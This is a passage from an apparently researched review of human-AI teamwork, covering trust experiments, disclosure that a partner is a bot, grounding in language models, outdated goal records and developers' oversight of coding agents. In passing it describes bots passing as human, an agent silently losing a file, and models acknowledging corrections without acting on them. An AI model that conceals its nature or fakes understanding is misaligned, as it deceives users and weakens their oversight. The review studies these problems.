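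Tulli and colleagues expected people to cooperate more with agents that explained their strategy, but found no significant difference (p = 0.57). People's trust depended on which strategy the agent used.

| Agents' strategy | Trust if they announced only the move | Trust if they explained the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Always help the band | 5.98 | 4.90 |
| Help only after a failed album | 3.81 | 4.89 |
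| Tit for tat | 4.95 | 5.51 |

There is only weak evidence that explaining selfish behaviour increases trust and explaining generous behaviour reduces it. The researchers analysed only 80 of the 120 participants, mostly because others had misunderstood the game. They kept 52 of the 60 people who heard the explanations and only 28 of the 60 who did not, so the remaining groups may have differed from the start. They also collected the data for the two groups separately instead of assigning people to them at random. Only six of the remaining participants rated generous agents that did not explain themselves. According to *Effects of Agents Transparency on Teamwork*, an abstract about the same research, the full sample produced few significant results.

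Research on human teams suggests why more visibility might not increase cooperation. In *See No Evil*, Steiger and Zultan (2011) had people contribute to a team's work one after another, with none, some or all of the earlier decisions visible to them. People who went early cooperated to encourage those who followed, but if everyone could see that somebody had not cooperated, cooperation broke down among those who came later.

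When individuals gained by not contributing, showing people some of the earlier decisions gave the best balance. People who decided early cooperated more than when no decisions were visible, and people who decided late cooperated more than when all earlier decisions were visible. When each contribution made the others more productive, partial visibility worked as well as full visibility. Showing less can therefore help when people's interests partly conflict, even if following every decision takes no effort.

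### Revealing that a partner is a machine

An agent can also reveal what it is, which is a separate matter from showing what it does. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, tested this with 698 people who played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. About half of the people played with another person and the rest with a bot, and in each group, about half were told the truth about their partner. (The bot learned as it played, rewarding cooperation and punishing repeated refusals.)

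People cooperated slightly more with bots (46%) than with other people (41%), whatever they had been told about their partner. But they cooperated about ten percentage points less if they believed their partner was a bot, which cancelled the bot's advantage. This effect persisted over 50 rounds. Telling a further 190 people that they would do better if they treated the bot like a human made essentially no difference.

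Some of the lasting effect may have come from the bot. It expected less from partners who often refused to cooperate, so it made fewer attempts to establish cooperation with them. A small prejudice among the human partners could therefore have sustained itself.

In the experiment, every player saw every move their partner made, and the label changed only what they believed about who was making it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effects of visible behaviour, though it is sometimes used as an argument against transparency. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues themselves distinguish between how machines think and who they are, and they suggest testing other disclosures, such as a description of how willing the bot is to cooperate.

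The effect of the label also seems to depend on the situation. The label barely affected scores in the drone experiment, where everybody had the same goal. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) calls it a recurrent finding that people cooperate less when they know their partner is a machine, but concludes that AI does not consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that the group's behaviour, not the partner's label, predicted cooperation when people saw only anonymous results for the whole group.

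People may also change their minds with experience. The page *Human-AI Cooperation*, about research by Bonnefon, Rahwan and others, lists a 2025 paper by Jiang and colleagues titled "Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners". People can learn that machines are good partners only if they know which partners are machines, so concealment may avoid the prejudice in the short run but keep people from ever losing it.

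Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues hold that the people who deal with bots should choose whether the bots may pass as human, since deciding for them would violate their autonomy and dignity. But a bot cannot ask for permission to hide what it is without giving itself away, so people would have to agree in advance to a general policy of concealment. The researchers compare this with orchestras that choose not to know who is playing by holding auditions behind a screen.

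The comparison is imperfect because a jury that cannot see the musicians can still hear how well they play, which is what it needs to know. A person who agreed to the policy would also know that any partner might be a machine. In the experiment, people cooperated more with bots they had been told were human. If people could no longer trust such statements, that gain might shrink, and they might become more suspicious of human partners too.

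Commenting on the study in Nature Middle East (2019), the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt hoped that "we default to a right to know in most situations". Mittelstadt wanted this right at least wherever an interaction could cause material or psychological harm. Contact with other people can have benefits that are hard to measure, and a developer who looks only at efficiency can easily overlook them.

Hiding that an agent is software also gives its teammates false expectations of it. This hardly matters in the prisoner's dilemma, because there are only two possible moves and nobody has to help anybody else. But someone who takes an agent for a human colleague will expect it to speak up when something goes wrong, so they will have no reason to check if it loses a file and says nothing.

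## Keeping understanding current in long-running work

Expectations about an agent can also start out right and become wrong later. Suppose Anna and Joost are now developing a program with a coding agent. On Monday they write in a shared goal file that the program must open documents in an old format. On Wednesday, while Joost is away, Anna and the customer agree to drop this requirement, but nobody edits the file. The agent reads the file on Thursday and spends the night making the old format work. A better display would not have prevented this, because the file was already easy to see and accurately recorded a decision that no longer held.

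People's understanding of the agent can go out of date too, as the agent learns from them. Lou and colleagues point out that a model update, new standing instructions or wider access to tools can also make an agent behave differently from one session to the next, sometimes without its users knowing, though they have no data on how often this happens.

### Grounding and repair

People keep their understanding of one another current largely by talking. Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described this process as *grounding* in 1991. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) summarises their account. One person says something, and the other gives evidence of understanding it, such as an "uh-huh", a relevant reply or continued attention. If they seem to have misunderstood each other, they ask, rephrase or correct. They move on once they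 understand each other well enough for their current purpose.

If Anna tells Joost that they are dropping the old format, he might ask whether that applies to opening documents as well as saving them. If she says it does, he might reply that he will remove the import code. His question uncovers an ambiguity, and his reply shows her what he has understood. If she had only edited the goal file, she would not have known whether he had read it or how he had interpreted it.

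Grounding also saves effort. Giving a rough description and letting the other person ask questions is often easier than composing a perfect one. If the other person never asks, the speaker has to do all the work in advance. When pairs of people repeatedly describe unfamiliar figures to each other, they agree on names for the figures and need fewer words over time.

Written exchanges let people reread and edit messages, but a misunderstanding can run through several of them before anyone notices. The reasons for a decision are especially easy to lose. Poelitz and colleagues describe a study in which people planned a bank's layout by text. Those with a shared workspace remembered the arguments for their solutions better than those without one, but remembered the solutions themselves no better. People seem to make sure they agree on a decision with or without a workspace, but to forget the reasons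 unless they are recorded somewhere.

### Whether language models do the same

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, took 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which people gave emotional support, taught English or asked for donations. At each of the supporter's, teacher's or fundraiser's turns, they gave a language model the conversation so far and had it write the next message. They then counted clarifying questions, follow-up questions and messages that only acknowledged what the other person had said. The model was 77.5% less likely than people to write one of these.

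The main model was GPT-3.5, and the gap between it and people varied by type of conversation. In the emotional support conversations, 28% of people's messages but only 11% of the model's contained a follow-up question. In the teaching conversations, both rates were about 12%. Training models on people's preferences between answers made grounding moves rarer. Making a model ask more often is easier than making it ask at the right time. A different prompt raised the model's rate of follow-up questions in emotional support to 42%, well above the human rate, but its timing still agreed only weakly with people's (0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

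*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) studied records of real chats with later OpenAI models. Users clarified something in 6% of their messages and the models in 2%, the same rate as people who played the assistant in a comparison set of conversations. But about 18% of users' messages to the models corrected a misunderstanding, compared with 3% of messages to the human assistants. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different.

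The same researchers also gave models opening requests that were likely to need a question in reply. GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the other models tested asked an appropriate question only about 2% of the time. The researchers chose the requests with a forecasting program that was only somewhat better than chance overall, but they kept only the cases where it was both confident and correct.

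Nobody seems to have repeated these counts with the strongest models of late 2026. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) reports that ten models still tended to answer too soon and did worse as conversations grew longer. But some products now ask questions before starting work, so the older percentages probably understate how often current agents ask.

An agent's question helps only if the agent uses the answer. According to *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026), a model can receive the right information, acknowledge it and still answer from its old interpretation. People treat an acknowledgement as evidence of understanding, so acknowledging information without using it may mislead them more than not replying. *Is That Clear?* (2026) also warns that people who have answered an agent's questions may feel understood and check its work less carefully. Anna could better judge whether the agent had understood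 her if it listed the files it now planned to delete.

### Records and their current status

In the example, nobody was talking to the agent when the requirement changed. Lindley and colleagues at Microsoft Research studied this kind of problem and introduced the term *coordination continuity* in November 2026. It means the extent to which collaborators keep a workable basis for actions that depend on one another as the work progresses.

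They separate durable records from the status of each record. The records cover the team's goals, its plans and commitments, and who can do or decide what. A record's status determines how people should use it now. A goal may be current or historical. Later work may have upheld or replaced a plan, and some members may accept it while others oppose it. Status can also differ between people. For example, one colleague may consider a result well enough checked to build on, while another does not.

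A team also needs ways to check and update a record's status. Members can ask whether a goal still holds, have someone verify a result, or add the reasons for a decision to the shared record so that people who missed the meeting can understand it. An agent that acts on records needs these methods as much as a person does.

Lindley and colleagues describe the work as a cycle of building, acting, drifting and rebuilding. Anna and Joost built a shared basis on Monday. It drifted on Wednesday, and on Thursday the agent acted on it as if nothing had changed. To rebuild it, they would have to correct the goal and make sure Joost and the agent both worked from the new one. The stages can come in a different order, and drift can be useful when it means people are exploring different ideas.

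Rebuilding understanding after every small change would take too much time. The researchers therefore want systems to prompt it at *consequential moments*, when an action depends on a record whose status is uncertain and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to other people's work. If the agent keeps its changes in a separate copy of the program, a night's wasted work is easy to discard. Checking the goal would be more important before the agent sent the program to customers.

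Three cases inform the framework. The first is a small scientific team that shared a repository with its agents. Before an analysis, an agent asked the team structured questions one at a time, and three members gave three different answers to one of them. The team settled such differences by talking, but didn't record much of the discussion in the repository. When members handed work over, their colleagues often received the code without the reasons behind it.

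A machine-learning research team of seven instead relied on weekly and fortnightly meetings. Between meetings, members sometimes thought they were pursuing the same objective but interpreted its priorities differently, and nobody noticed until they next met. Members also reported that agents increased the amount of code and analysis the team produced, which widened the gap between that output and what any one person understood.

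The third case is the researchers' own workplace, where they kept goals, specifications and meeting transcripts in a repository for people and agents. Agents consulted the goals first, but the team often didn't update them when its thinking changed. The newer thinking was often in the 186 meeting transcripts, but nothing marked which parts still mattered.

These cases illustrate the framework but don't test it, as Lindley and colleagues acknowledge. Two are small studies based mainly on interviews and observation, and in the third the researchers studied themselves. None of them shows how often outdated records mislead agents, or whether labelling a record's status would prevent this. To test that, researchers could give half of a group of teams goals with an owner and a review date, then compare how often agents in each half act on goals their team has abandoned. Because a wrong label may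 be worse than none, they would also have to measure the time teams spend keeping the labels up to date.

### Written context for coding agents

Programmers already keep one such record for their agents. A *context file*, often named AGENTS.md, sits in a project's repository and tells coding agents how the project is organised and what conventions to follow. More than 60,000 public repositories have one. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help. Four agents attempted 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written context files, and 300 tasks from a standard benchmark whose projects had none. The agents worked with no context file, with a model-written one or, for the first set of tasks, with the developers' own.

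| Context file | Change in success rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a model, standard benchmark | −0.5% | 0.87 |
| Written by a model, 12 projects | −2% | 0.37 |
| Written by developers, 12 projects | +2.4% | 0.21 |

None of these changes was significant, but the files raised the cost of running the agents by over 20% on average. The agents did follow the instructions. For example, they used one installation tool 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains the extra cost. But overviews of the project did not help them find the relevant files sooner.

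Some evidence on such files is positive. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites another study that found efficiency gains, though that study did not control for how the agents received the file.

The agents tested by Gloaguen and colleagues did about as well without the context files, so the result does not show that recorded context is necessary, though Lindley and colleagues interpret it as a sign that such context is necessary but not sufficient. The agents could probably learn most of what they needed from the task description and the code. A file might be much more useful for recording information that is not in the code, such as a customer's decision to drop a format. The experiment also tested agents working alone on single Python tasks, using models that newer ones have since overtaken, and it did not measure whether the files help people and agents coordinate. It does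 suggest that agents tend to follow instructions in these files, which is a problem when an instruction is out of date.

### What the agent needs to know about people

To decide what to tell Joost, the agent has to estimate what he already knows. Mirsky and colleagues add that, in a group, the agent's model must also track whose belief it represents and whether that belief is still current. Anna knows that the requirement is gone, but Joost does not. An agent that stored a single belief for "the team" could not represent this difference, so it would have no reason to tell Joost.

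An agent could detect from what team members do that their beliefs differ, much as an observer infers an agent's goal from its path. It would estimate the probability of each combination of beliefs the team members might hold, then add up the probabilities of the combinations in which their beliefs differ to get the chance of a mismatch.

Suppose the agent initially gives a 90% chance that Anna and Joost agree, with 45% on keeping the format and 45% on dropping it. Someone who wants to keep the format preserves it in 80% of their changes, and someone who thinks it is gone preserves it in 20%. Joost makes a change that preserves the format, and Anna makes one that removes it.

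| Joost's belief | Anna's belief | Before | Likelihood of both changes | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Keep | 0.45 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Drop | Drop | 0.45 | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Keep | Drop | 0.05 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.18 |
| Drop | Keep | 0.05 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.01 |

The chance of a mismatch has risen from 10% to 19%. It reaches 47% after a second pair of changes like these and 78% after a third. If an undetected mismatch would waste an hour of the team's time and raising the question takes 15 minutes, the agent should raise it once the chance exceeds 25%, which happens after the second pair.

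In a 2021 paper cited by Lindley and colleagues, Seo and colleagues demonstrate Bayesian inference of this kind in simulated healthcare scenarios. The method needs a model of the task and of how teammates with each belief would act. Designers can specify these for a fixed medical procedure, but doing so is much harder for a software project whose goals change. Like the observer in the hall, the agent can also choose only from the beliefs on its list. If Joost kept the old format because he needed it for a test, the agent would wrongly conclude that he had missed the news.

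Language models do not need such a list, but they may misread people in other ways. In *Humans' ALMANAC* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), 25 pairs of people played a map game by text chat, in which a guide described a route and a follower drew it. Participants then reviewed their 2,987 actions and chose labels for how clear the team's goal had been to them, whether they thought their partner had understood, and what they had been trying to do. Six models had to predict these labels from the preceding interaction. The table shows how often GPT-5.5 was right when the guide could see the drawing.

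| Label | Followers | Guides |
|---|---|---|
| Team goal | 72% | 41% |
| Partner's intent | 75% | 37% |
| Own reasoning | 60% | 29% |

Even the results for followers are less impressive than they look. In the test sessions of this kind, about 71% of the labels for the partner's intent were "understood and aligned" across both roles, so a program that always gave this answer might have done nearly as well as GPT-5.5. A much smaller model that the researchers trained on the data reached 84% for followers but only 40% for guides. The test used only six of the 25 sessions, so differences between models may be partly due to chance.

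The low scores for guides matter more for human-agent teams, because a person who gives an agent instructions is in the guide's position. Much of what a guide is thinking about, such as the rest of the route, never appears in the messages. An agent in the follower's role would most need to infer what the guide is thinking, and the models were worst at this kind of inference.

Information about what people thought also did little to help the models predict what those people would do. When GPT-5.5 received the follower's own labels, its accuracy at predicting the type of the follower's next action rose only from 56% to 58%. More visibility did not clearly help the people either. Pairs in which the guide could see the drawing reported more agreement, but their routes were no more accurate (65%, compared with 67% for the other pairs).

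### Four points at which to inspect the work

If agents cannot reliably infer what people think, people need chances to notice when an agent is working from the wrong idea. D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues (2025) say in *ADEPTS* that an agent should expose its inputs, reasoning, plans and past actions in enough depth to support oversight. The depth needed depends on when the person looks.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and finds that they oversaw coding agents at four points. The table adds what each point requires and which part of teamwork it mainly supports.

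| Point | What must be visible | Mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Limits set in advance | What the agent may change, its default settings and the instructions it will follow | Coordination |
| Joint planning | How the agent interprets the goal, its assumptions, its steps and what counts as finished | Information exchange and coordination |
| Live monitoring | The current step, departures from the plan and signs of trouble | Backup |
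| Later review | What changed and why, which checks the agent ran and what remains open | Backup, and information exchange with whoever continues the work |

People can rely on limits on an agent's behavior without watching it, much as they rely on traffic rules. One developer keeps a list of things the agent may never delete. Other developers used the default settings, and several felt they had little control over how their agent worked. A limit is hard to rely on if people can't tell whether it is in force. For example, the agent in Google's team chat agreed to respond less often, but nobody could see what had changed.

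Joint planning is the closest of the four to grounding, since the agent presents its interpretation and the developer can correct it before any work begins. *Waypoint* (2026) recommends that plans show their assumptions, the sources of those assumptions, and the criteria for accepting the result. If the agent had listed "must open the old format, according to Monday's goal file" as an assumption, Anna could have corrected it in seconds.

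She would have had to read the plan, though. *Waypoint* reports that engineers approved 82% of the plans that a system called HULA generated for them, but an approval does not show how carefully anyone read the plan. In He and colleagues' experiment, taking part in planning did not make people better at judging when to trust the agent. One way to measure careful reading would be to put a known mistake into some of the plans and count how many people catch it.

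The developers rarely monitored agents live, and most never set out to read an agent's reasoning as it worked. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Even then, stepping in to help was difficult. One developer found that an agent did not get back on track after a correction, and had to stop it and start again with a new prompt.

Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the developers could do without live monitoring because they gave agents small, quick tasks. Going without it is less safe when an agent works through the night. Constant approval requests are a poor substitute because they burden people. Mirsky and colleagues also point out that an agent gains little by asking someone who lacks the context, time or expertise to respond. A few checks at consequential moments would take less attention, provided each one reminds the person what the decision depends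 on.

The developers discussed reviewing the agent's work afterward more than any other kind of oversight. One reads and approves every line, partly because colleagues in meetings rely on developers to know exactly how their code works. Five treated the agreed plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, and several relied on test results instead of reading the code. Neither the plan nor the tests would reveal the problem in Anna's project, because the agent followed its plan and the old format now passes all its tests. The team would find it only if someone asked whether they still wanted the format.

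The interviews cannot show which point catches the most mistakes, because the researchers did not measure results. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the researchers' company, and all 17 regularly used agents for tasks that were small by the standards of late 2026.

*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) starts from Thomas Sheridan's older description of how people supervise machines, in which they plan, teach, monitor, intervene and finally learn, using what they learned in the next plan. The four points leave out this last stage. If Anna discovers on Friday what the agent has done and only deletes its changes, the requirement is still in the goal file, Joost still believes in it, and the agent may start on the old format again that evening.
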